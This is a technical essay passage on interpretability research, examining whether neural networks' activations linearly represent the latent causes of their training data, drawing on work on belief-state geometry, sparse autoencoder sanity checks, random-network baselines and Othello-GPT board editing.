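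The causes of a text often can't be determined from the text alone. Liu and colleagues mention a speaker's intent and tone, which may shape a sentence without being recoverable from it. The best prediction then averages over the possible causes. An average of log-linear probabilities is generally not log-linear, which is why the right-hand column of the French table levels off.

Log-linearity can fail even when the text settles everything. Suppose a text states the colours of two boxes, each red or blue, and the next word is "same" or "different". Code red as 1 and blue as −1. Any score $s$ that is linear in the two colours, with or without a constant, satisfies

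$$s(1, 1) + s(-1, -1) = s(1, -1) + s(-1, 1).$$

If $s$ is the log-odds of "same", both terms on the left should be positive and both on the right negative, which is impossible.

The premise holds if we count the product $z_1 z_2$ as a further cause, and the theorem then implies that the last activation contains the product. But the process that painted the boxes has only two variables. The theorem's "latent causes" are whatever quantities the next word depends on log-linearly, and the network may have to compute some of them from the actual causes. Defining one cause for every combination of concept values would make any dependence log-linear, but it would require a very wide layer, since twenty binary concepts have more than a million combinations.

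Nobody knows how many quantities the next word depends on, but we do know the width of a model's last layer, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders with over 100,000 features on such models evidently expect more features than coordinates. If even 5,000 of those features had independent effects on the next word, the theorem about narrow layers would apply instead.

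#### Close to the optimum

A model can come very close to the optimum and still have the wrong representation, so the premise that training reaches the optimum is not a harmless idealisation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this with a construction in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*.

Suppose a network has four classes and two neurons, and the output weights for the classes point north, east, south and west with length $\rho$. Each input's activation has length 1 and points in the direction of its class. The correct class then scores $\rho$, its two neighbours score 0 and the opposite class scores $-\rho$. A second network is the same except that the east and south classes swap directions.

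No linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. In the first network, the activations for the north and south classes are opposites, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second network they are perpendicular. The predictions differ only in which wrong classes receive slightly more probability. Raising $\rho$ from 3 to 10 reduces the KL divergence between the networks' predictions from 0.13 to about 0.0005, while each network's activations stay the same.

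Nielsen and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation they built. As they lengthened the output weights from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but linear agreement between the representations, measured from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001. They also show that if every input has only one correct label, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have representations that are far from linearly equivalent, so at most one of the two representations could be linear in the causes.

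Language is vulnerable to this because in many contexts only a few next words are plausible. The theorems rely on exact probabilities for all words, including those that barely affect the loss. After "The capital of France is", a model can put nearly all its probability on "Paris" without getting the relative odds of "seven" and "although" right, but the subtraction in the proof depends on those odds as much as any others.

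It is less clear how often training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional activations on ten classes. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another it lay between those for cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a linear agreement of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so the networks performed similarly but did not make nearly identical predictions. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. In experiments on simulated data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

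Nielsen and colleagues can guarantee that two models have similar representations if the models are close under a distance that compares the logarithms of their label probabilities, so that rare labels count. For a layer with $M$ coordinates, their bound is informative only if this distance is below $1/(2M)$, which is about 0.00065 for 768 coordinates. The image classifiers they trained were not close enough for the bound to apply, even with two coordinates.

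Defenders of the transfer argument can reply that the theorem's assumptions may be sufficient but not necessary. The simulations give this some support, since linear recovery was still 99.6% when the causes had a normal distribution, which the theorem excludes. But the simulations used at most 20 causes, and recovery was already getting worse as that number grew.

### What the layer contains and how it got there

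If all five premises hold, the theorem implies that the network computes with the recovered causes as well as encoding them, because the output layer acts directly on the activation. In the example with three classes, take the base causes $(1, 0)$ and a source with $z_1 = -1$. Replacing the first cause with the source's value changes the activation to the one for $(-1, 0)$, and the scores become −1, 0 and 1, which are the true scores for those causes. The recovered causes therefore pass the test by intervention and count as computed features of the last layer. The researcher still has to find the right directions, since the theorem leaves the linear map unknown.

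This covers only the final step, in which the network multiplies by $U$ and applies softmax. The proofs treat everything before that step as a single function $f$ from inputs to activations, and assume only that $f$ is continuous and minimises the loss. Two networks can compute the same final activations in different ways. For example, one could locate the robot by its outline and another by its shadow. If every training picture shows both, the two networks produce the same activations on all of them, and the theorem holds for both. They would give different answers for a picture with the shadow erased.

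The network that returns the larger of two numbers, from the section on computed features, is another case, since its output alone does not reveal its method and explaining the method requires the earlier layers. Nielsen and colleagues still call identifiability an open problem for those layers, and the near-identifiability theorem for intermediate layers applies only when the rest of the network barely distorts distances. Even then, the theorem describes what each layer contains but not how the network computes it from the layer before.

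## When the data do not determine the cause

Most theorems that recover latent causes from a trained network assume that the input determines those causes. Often it doesn't. If the ball hides the robot, many positions of the robot produce the same picture, and the network has the same activations for all of them. An activation $h(x)$ is a function of the input, so it contains no information about the cause beyond what $x$ already contains:

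$$p(z \mid x, h(x)) = p(z \mid x).$$

A deterministic network can therefore represent at most the probability of an uncertain cause given the input. It can also represent less, or hold the evidence in some other form. Researchers may not notice the difference if they rely on a probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from activations, because a probe can predict an uncertain cause very well.

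### Three readings of a hidden bit

Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An instrument reads it three times, and each reading is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A network receives the three readings and has to predict a fourth. By Bayes' rule, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine, and each reading of 0 divides them by nine, so the best prediction depends only on the number of 1s.

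| Number of 1s | How often this happens | Probability that the bit is 1 | Best probability that the fourth reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.5% | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 13.5% | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 36.5% | 0.001 | 0.101 |

A network can make the best possible predictions by adding up the readings in one layer and turning the sum into a probability in the next. A probe trained to predict the bit from the sum will learn to answer 1 when the sum is at least 2. This is a majority vote, and it is correct unless two or more readings are wrong:

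$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

A researcher could easily present this 97.2% as evidence that the network represents the bit, when the network holds only a count. A better network or probe would not raise the accuracy, because even the best guess from the readings is wrong 2.8% of the time.

An intervention can test whether the sum represents the bit or a count of the evidence. Suppose the bit was 0 in two runs, with readings 1, 1 and 0 in the first and 0, 0 and 0 in the second. Copying the sum from the first run into the second changes the output from about 0.1 to 0.82, as expected if the sum is a count. If the sum represented the bit, the output would stay near 0.1. The value 0.82 also rules out a stored majority vote, because a network that kept only the vote could do no better than predict 0.878 for sums of both 2 and 3.

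The probability of the bit is harder to distinguish from other summaries of the same evidence. A straight-line function of the sum predicts this probability with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.94, and the log-odds of the fourth reading, which a softmax output layer needs, predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.997. A probe that fits a probability almost perfectly is therefore good evidence that the network combines the evidence correctly, but weaker evidence about how it stores the result.

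### Belief states

In a sequence, the hidden cause can change between observations. The usual description is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a machine with a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state (possibly the same one), with probabilities that depend only on its current state. $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$.

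Someone who knows these probabilities but observes only the tokens can calculate how likely each hidden state is. This distribution is the belief state $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities. After a new token $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator gives the probability of each new state together with the token, and dividing by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Belief" is a technical term here for the result of this calculation.

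Mess3, a standard test case, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies one version in which, at each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. Before any tokens, the belief state is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. After A it is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, and after a further B it is about $(0.32, 0.51, 0.17)$. Because the hidden state can change at any step, no sequence of tokens determines it with certainty. Even an endless run of As raises the probability of the first state to only about 0.82.

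The machine has only three hidden states, but there are infinitely many possible belief states. If we plot the belief states as points in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state, they form a fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences without giving it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from its activations to the belief states, which they could calculate exactly. A two-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations reproduced the fractal.

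A linear map from 64 coordinates to two might produce a convincing picture by chance, so the experiment included controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not create it. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about equally well on the other 80%. When the belief states were shuffled among the inputs before fitting, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

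In Mess3, the probabilities of the next token determine the belief state, so the process can't be used to test whether a network represents more than its next prediction. Other processes can be used for this, such as one Shai and colleagues describe that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. After the tokens 0, 1, the next token is the random bit, and the one after it must be 0. After 1, 0, the next token is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 0.75. The two sequences therefore lead to different belief states but the same prediction for the next token.

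A network that reads one token at a time and carries forward only its own state has to keep such beliefs apart, or its later predictions will suffer. This is less obvious for a transformer, which can look back at the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore tested a transformer on the RRXOR process, which emits two random bits and then a bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The activations of all the layers together contained the belief states in linear form, but those of any single layer did not. Distances between the beliefs in this representation matched distances between the true belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between the next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

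They seem to have measured the distances after fitting the map to the belief states. If so, a good fit would by itself bring the first figure close to 1, and the comparison is less independent than it looks. The informative finding is that such a fit exists, which means the layers hold information not needed for the next prediction.

The representation need not be linear, either. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They also say that they did not test whether their trained networks use the beliefs to make Bayesian updates, so their experiments show that the beliefs are activation features but not whether they are computed features.

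### How attention changes the update

The belief update is recursive, since each belief state depends on the one before. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, instead adds up one vector from each earlier token, using nonnegative weights, and does this for all positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues asked what a single-layer transformer would do in place of the recursive update.

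They found that attention starts from the average probabilities and adds a separate correction for each token. Write $S_d$ for the hidden state at position $d$ and $Z_s$ for the token at position $s$, whose observed value is $z_s$. The sum is

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

Each bracket is the change that one token would cause if it were the only token observed. In the version of Mess3 above, the correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 for every step back in time. Applying the formula to three sequences gives these probabilities for the first hidden state:

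| Tokens | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A, A, A | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Endless run of As | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum overstates the evidence in a run of As because it treats each A as if the others had not already made the first state likely.

Before the last part of the network, the activations formed a fractal close to the one this formula predicts, which is visibly different from the fractal of exact beliefs. The next layer, a nonlinear network applied to each position separately, then transformed this shape into nearly the fractal of exact beliefs. The attention weights also decreased with distance at the predicted rate.

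The theory also made a prediction about machines that tend to leave their current state. In Mess3, the correction is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ for each step back, where $x$ is the probability of moving to a particular other state. When $x$ is above one third, this factor is negative, so a token's effect changes sign at every step. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights are non-negative, and transformers with one head made worse predictions. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, as the theory requires.

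These are small networks trained on one family of machines, and the formula fits gradually less well as the probability that a state emits its own token falls below 0.2 or rises above 0.6. Within this setting, though, the experiments explain a feature that someone analyzing only the data would not look for. The output of attention gets its form from the way attention combines tokens, and it is neither a cause of the tokens nor the correct probability of a cause.

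### Sources with several parts

The processes so far had one hidden state at a time, while text and pictures depend on many things at once. Five independent machines with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ joint states, so a joint belief about them needs 242 numbers. If the beliefs about each machine stay independent, ten numbers, two per machine, contain the same information. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns the joint belief or the separate ones. They combined the outputs of five sources into one of 432 tokens, so that nothing in a token showed that it had five parts.

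After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The expected number is 10 if the network represents the sources separately and 135 if it represents them jointly. Each source had its own subspace, and the subspaces were nearly perpendicular. Larger models with 480 coordinates, enough for a joint representation, also kept the beliefs separate.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones. The five sources still ran independently, but the correct beliefs about them now depended on one another. A token that fits badly with what one source was likely to emit is probably noise, so it should count for less as evidence about the other four. Keeping a separate belief about each source therefore loses some predictive accuracy. The networks still used about 10 dimensions at first, at every level of noise. With little noise they stayed there, and with more they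 later spread into additional dimensions.

This result is encouraging for interpretability because the networks learned the true parts of the source, even though this made their predictions less accurate. But if training tends to produce separate parts even when they don't lower the loss, then separate subspaces in a network are weaker evidence that the world consists of separate parts.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any sequence with two streams, such as the moves of two players, can be described exactly as two agents responding to each other, whatever produced it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each move given everything before it, so one can assign the factors for one stream to one agent and the rest to the other. A dialogue written by a single playwright therefore has the same statistics as some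 conversation between two speakers.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on data that two interacting machines had actually produced. Linear maps from the last layer recovered the beliefs about each machine with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When they replaced the belief about one machine with a belief from another sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the prediction Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. Networks trained on some of the other processes they tried did not respond to such edits in the same way. So the beliefs are computed features in at least some of these networks. By the theorem, a network trained on the playwright's dialogue could contain the same two beliefs.

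### Different machines, the same data

The three readings can also come from a machine that has no hidden bit. It keeps a record of how many 1s and 0s it has produced and uses this record to draw the next reading. The first reading is a fair coin toss. After a single 1, the next reading is 1 with probability 0.82, and after two 1s, with probability 0.890. The sequence 1, 1, 1 then has probability

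$$0.5 \times 0.82 \times 0.890 = 0.365,$$

exactly as often as when a hidden bit causes all three readings. Every other sequence has the same probability under both accounts too.

The count is a cause of the next reading in the machine with the record, but only evidence about a cause in the machine with the hidden bit. A network trained on either machine's data could learn the same weights and compute the same count. Whether the count is a cause of the data depends on which machine produced them, and this cannot be determined from the network or the data.

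This ambiguity is general, because infinitely many HMMs can generate any given process, as Shai and colleagues note in the 2024 paper. *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) gives a way to tell whether two machines generate the same process, even if their memory is quantum. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a continuous range of states, whereas an ordinary bit has two. If two machines with one qubit each generate every seven-token sequence with the same probability, the same is true of all longer sequences.

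They also construct a standard model that depends only on the process, using the probabilities of a suitable set of continuations after a suitable set of histories. Its state is a short list of numbers, and the probability of every possible future is a linear function of them. No other model of this linear kind has fewer numbers in its state. However, these numbers may be negative, so in general they are not the probabilities of any hidden states.

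Networks appear to learn this compact description. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on three processes:

| Process | Smallest machine that generates it |
|---|---|
| Mess3 | An ordinary HMM with three states |
| Bloch Walk | A quantum machine with one qubit; no finite HMM can generate it |
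| Moon | A more general linear model with three dimensions; no finite HMM or finite quantum machine can generate it |

The Bloch Walk shows what such a description looks like. Its belief state is a point in a disc with horizontal and vertical coordinates $u$ and $v$. With the settings in the experiment, the probabilities of the four possible tokens are

$$0.25 \pm 0.069\,v \quad \text{and} \quad 0.25 \pm 0.069\,u.$$

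Each token pushes the point towards a different side of the disc. From the centre, the token 0 moves it to $v \approx 0.27$, which raises the chance of another 0 from 25% to 26.9%. Any network can store the point as two real numbers, without quantum hardware.

In all three cases, a linear map turned the networks' activations into the belief states of the smallest machine. The angles between beliefs in the networks matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00. When Riechers and colleagues instead fitted the belief states of ordinary HMMs that depend only on the last three tokens, the $R^2$ for Bloch Walk and Moon was between 0.36 and 0.56. Networks with random weights also gave poor fits.

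The comparison rules out one alternative explanation, that the networks only track recent tokens. But it uses only one memory length, and a longer memory would approximate the process better. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses the same type of approximation as a baseline for full-size language models, because a model can predict tokens from an HMM well without representing the belief state.

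An ordinary program can produce the tokens by storing $u$ and $v$ and drawing random numbers, so the disc does not show that a quantum device wrote them. Another program might produce them using far more memory. Riechers and colleagues write that the geometry depends only on the process, not on the model that generates it. Researchers can at best recover this geometry, up to a linear map, from a well-trained network. They can use it to rule out machines that are unable to generate the process, but not to tell which of the remaining machines produced the tokens.

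This also limits the common argument that good prediction requires a model of the underlying reality. A good predictor has to distinguish histories that lead to different futures, but it doesn't have to represent the process that makes those futures different. For Mess3, it must track infinitely many beliefs, although the machine has three states. To get from the beliefs to the real cause, a researcher needs information from outside the network, such as knowledge of how the data were produced or an experiment on the source.

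### When the input almost settles the cause

Defenders of the view that networks represent causes can reasonably reply that, in much of the data people care about, the input leaves little doubt about the cause. With 11 readings of the hidden bit instead of three, a majority vote is wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. The probability is then nearly always close to 0 or 1, so for most purposes a network that represents the probability is equivalent to one that represents the bit.

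In a board game such as Othello, the moves determine the position on the board, so the only correct belief is certainty about that position. Shai and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers have found the board state in the activations of transformers trained on lists of Othello moves.

Some theorems about language models assume that a text determines the concepts behind it, at least approximately. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) shows that a model's representations are linearly related to the log-probabilities of those concepts. One condition is that the remaining uncertainty about the concepts, given the text, goes to zero. In the example of the bit, three readings still leave 0.14 of the original one bit of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues, whose similar formula appeared in the previous section, assume only that the text approximately determines its concepts, and they accept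 that this rules out exact identifiability.

Experiments with text give some support. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on documents in which a hidden variable with eight states influenced the wording. A linear map from the model's activations recovered a noisy version of the probabilities that an ideal observer would calculate. A comparison model that had seen the eight states as often, but had not learned how one state limits the next, did almost as well, with an $R^2$ only about 0.08 lower. The paper's explanation is that after enough tokens in one state, the ideal observer is nearly certain of it, so any model that recognises the state will look as if it tracks the probabilities.

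The same result shows that a cause is hard to distinguish from a belief by testing on typical inputs, because the two differ on ambiguous inputs. Those may be rare in a test set and still be the cases in which a mistake matters most. Longer inputs do not always remove the ambiguity. In Mess3, the state changes so often that old tokens stop being informative about the current state before new ones can determine it.

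Near-certainty about a hidden bit also doesn't establish which machine produced the data. The machine that keeps a record of its readings will, in the long run, produce either about 90% 1s or about 90% 0s. A few dozen readings are enough to tell which, and a network trained on such sequences could represent the answer with almost no uncertainty. A researcher might reasonably say the network has recovered a hidden bit, even though this machine has none.

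## Experiments comparing causes in the data with features the network uses

Suppose a researcher recovers a cause of the data from one layer's activations and confirms that the match is close. It is tempting to conclude that the network computes this cause and uses it. That conclusion needs several further premises:

- The method found the cause itself, and not another direction that gets similar scores.
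- The activations contain the cause because of what the network learned. An untrained network would not contain it just as clearly.
- Later layers depend on the component that the researcher found.
- The network relies on the cause, and not on a substitute that was good enough for its training task.

Researchers have run experiments on all four, and each premise can fail.

### Good scores from a poor dictionary

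To test the first premise, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each synthetic activation from about 20 of them, so they knew which directions an autoencoder should recover. They gave every autoencoder the correct number of dictionary directions and active features.

When all 3,200 directions were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three closely matched only 3.

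Real features differ greatly in frequency, so in a second version the most common directions were active in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. With these settings, the most common 9% of the directions account for about 59% of the activity, so a dictionary can reconstruct the activations fairly well without the rest. Leaving a rare cause out of the dictionary therefore barely increases the reconstruction error.

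Real activations come with no list of correct directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that they had prevented from learning properly. One version kept its dictionary directions at their random starting values. Another kept its encoder at random values. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the directions could move, but the cosine of the angle between each direction and its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. They trained all of these mainly on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and they summarise the results as follows:

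| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: how well a written description predicts which texts activate a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: how well single features predict labels such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: whether swapping features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The table overstates how well the random baselines do, because the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are not fully random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but a move that large can give it a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. With the directions completely fixed, the explained variance was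 only 0.58 and the editing score 0.57 to 0.62. Only probing was unaffected, with a score of 0.70 for both the fixed and the learned directions at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, for any concept, some of the tens of thousands of features will match it by chance.

The editing scores matter most here because a successful edit is supposed to show that a network uses a feature. In this test, a program learns which features to copy from one prompt to another, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A large set of random directions can jointly cover the part of the activation that encodes the country, even if none of them represents a country. So a successful edit of many features shows that the network depends on something they cover together, but it is weaker evidence that each dictionary direction is a computed feature.

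Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They propose that a new type of autoencoder should clearly beat the baselines before anyone claims it has found real features.

### What an untrained network already contains

A sparse cause can reach a layer's activations without any learning. Suppose that three causes produce the data, that only one is active at a time, and that they point in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Now multiply every data point by a matrix of arbitrary numbers:

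$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three directions become $(1, -1)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(-3, 0)$. The points still lie on three rays, and the distance along each ray is proportional to the size of the cause. An autoencoder trained on the output could recover all three causes, even though $W$ is arbitrary.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how far this goes in language models. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with these variants:

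- **All weights random.** Gaussian noise replaces every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- **All weights random except the embeddings.** The model keeps the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output.
- **Before training.** The model has the weights it started with.
- **Control.** The model keeps its trained weights, but every occurrence of a token enters as a fresh random vector, so no word has a consistent representation.

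Autoencoders were trained on several layers of each variant, and 100 features were sampled from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were ones that activated the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smaller models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Scores rose with model size for every variant except the control.

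The features of a random network can describe the text well. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "umbrella" is easy to describe accurately, and it carries information about any hidden cause that makes the word more likely, such as a conversation about rain. But the network did not learn to compute this feature, and later layers do not use it for any task, because their weights are random.

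To look for a difference that the scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more. In trained models, the entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

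High entropy alone does not establish abstraction, however. Because the control's tokens had no consistent representation, its features had high entropy at every layer but were nearly impossible to describe. A feature must also be describable to look like an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure abstraction.

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the similar scores. The input may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, as in the example with $W$. Or random layers may amplify sparse structure or even create it. To compare these explanations, they passed artificial data through a small random network and trained autoencoders on its inputs and outputs. Inputs made from sparse features were much easier to represent sparsely than Gaussian noise. The difference was much smaller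 for the outputs, which suggests that they are fairly sparse whatever the input. If that also happens in transformers, some describable features could reflect the architecture and have no counterpart among the causes of the data. They find some support for both explanations and leave open which matters more.

The result may be specific to text. Heap and colleagues note that in earlier work on chess, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that words are sparse in a way that matches their meaning, since a word like "serendipitous" appears rarely and only when it is relevant, while useful concepts in chess need not be rare. They also allow that autoencoders may learn more from trained models than average scores show.

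### Measuring the computation between features

An autoencoder might do better if its training accounted for the network's calculations as well as its activations. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. They train one autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output, looking for features where each output feature depends on only a few input features.

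The dependence is a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. Its entry $J_{ij}$ says how much output feature $i$ changes when input feature $j$ changes slightly. The training objective is

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, the hats mark reconstructions, and $k$ is the number of active features in each autoencoder. The last term penalises connections in the way that an ordinary autoencoder penalises activity.

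A small case shows what the extra term adds. Suppose that a layer doubles one number and triples another:

$$y_1 = 2x_1, \qquad y_2 = 3x_2.$$

With $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ as features, the Jacobian has the entries 2 and 3 and two zeros, so the sum of their sizes is 5. Now rotate both sets of features by 45 degrees, so that they mix the two numbers. The Jacobian becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

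and the sum is 6. The penalty favours the features in which the layer does two separate things. An ordinary autoencoder might choose either pair, depending on the distribution of the data.

For real models, the full matrix for a batch of text would have about a trillion entries. But only 32 features are active on each side, so at most 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes only these entries. With it, training the pair of autoencoders takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

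In Pythia-410M, the extra term removed most of the large connections with little loss in reconstruction quality. The trained network had sparser connections than a network with random weights even with ordinary autoencoders, and the extra term increased sparsity much more in the trained network. Connection sparsity therefore separates trained from random networks, although the written descriptions of the features learned with the extra term scored no better than those of ordinary features.

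A slope measures the effect of small changes to a feature, and a large change could have a different effect. Farnik and colleagues checked this by subtracting 1 from input features, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of the pairs they tested, the output feature changed by nearly the amount expected from the slope.

Their comparison counts connections above fixed thresholds, so a difference in the overall size of the slopes could in principle explain part of the gap between trained and random networks. The method also covers one MLP at a time, so a researcher still has to test whether the network's answer depends on the features the method connects. Its objective, like an ordinary autoencoder's, has no term for the process that produced the text.

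### Features that follow a grammar without affecting the output

The third premise, that later layers depend on what the researcher found, clearly failed in an early experiment on formal languages. These are artificial languages with exact rules, so researchers know what produced every string. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. More than 99% of the strings each transformer generated were valid.

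In the arithmetic language, an operator comes before the things it operates on. After "plus 3", the sequence needs one more expression to be complete, and after "plus plus 3" it needs two. To stop at the right place, the network must keep track of how many are missing. An autoencoder trained on the first of the network's two blocks learned a feature that was active exactly when one expression was missing. In the English fragment, another feature was active only on adjectives.

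Menon and colleagues then set these features to fixed values while the network generated text. If the network used the first feature to count, setting it high should have made the network stop after one more expression. In the four incomplete sequences they report, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the network added exactly the number needed, whether they set the feature to its largest value, the negative of that value, or zero. Changing the adjective feature barely changed the mix of nouns, verbs and other words.

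The network must use the count in some form, since it always added the right number of expressions. It may read the count from other features, or attention in the second block may compute it from the earlier tokens. The experiment shows only that this feature makes no difference. A researcher who relied on the close match between the feature and the grammar would have correctly concluded that the network counts, but would have misidentified where it does so.

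They next added a term to the autoencoder's training that rewards features with a predictable effect. The term takes two tokens with similar features, moves the features of the first partway towards those of the second, and penalises the autoencoder unless the network's output moves by the same proportion. After this change, raising the adjective feature did make the network produce more nouns, the only words that can follow an adjective in this grammar. The text also quickly became ungrammatical as the mix of words shifted.

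The new term worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and not for the bracket or arithmetic languages. Menon and colleagues explain that the term favours features whose effect on the output is close to linear. The words that can follow an adjective, a verb or an adverb are the same wherever it appears, so the network can look them up without attention. Counting depends on attention, which is far from linear. An objective that rewards effects on the output may therefore miss computed features that affect it less directly.

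These networks were tiny, and researchers have since edited larger models successfully through autoencoder features, as the editing scores for Gemma show. A general failure of such edits is therefore unlikely. But fixed random directions also reached editing scores of about 0.6 in those tests, so the later successes do not confirm individual features in the way Menon and colleagues tried to.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

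The best-known evidence that a network computes and uses a cause of its data comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only a list of moves, such as C5 or D6, and had to predict the next one. The board position is a latent cause of the data because it determines which moves are legal.

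The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. This copy's error rate on all games was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. A small nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This comparison matters because the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board even if the network had not, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. The probe evidently could not do this from the random network's activations.

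For the editing test, they changed the activations until the probe reported one disc as having a different colour, and then let the network continue. They did this at the latest move, in the fifth-to-last layer onwards, because the later layers otherwise partly restored the original board from earlier moves. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves:

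| Positions | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

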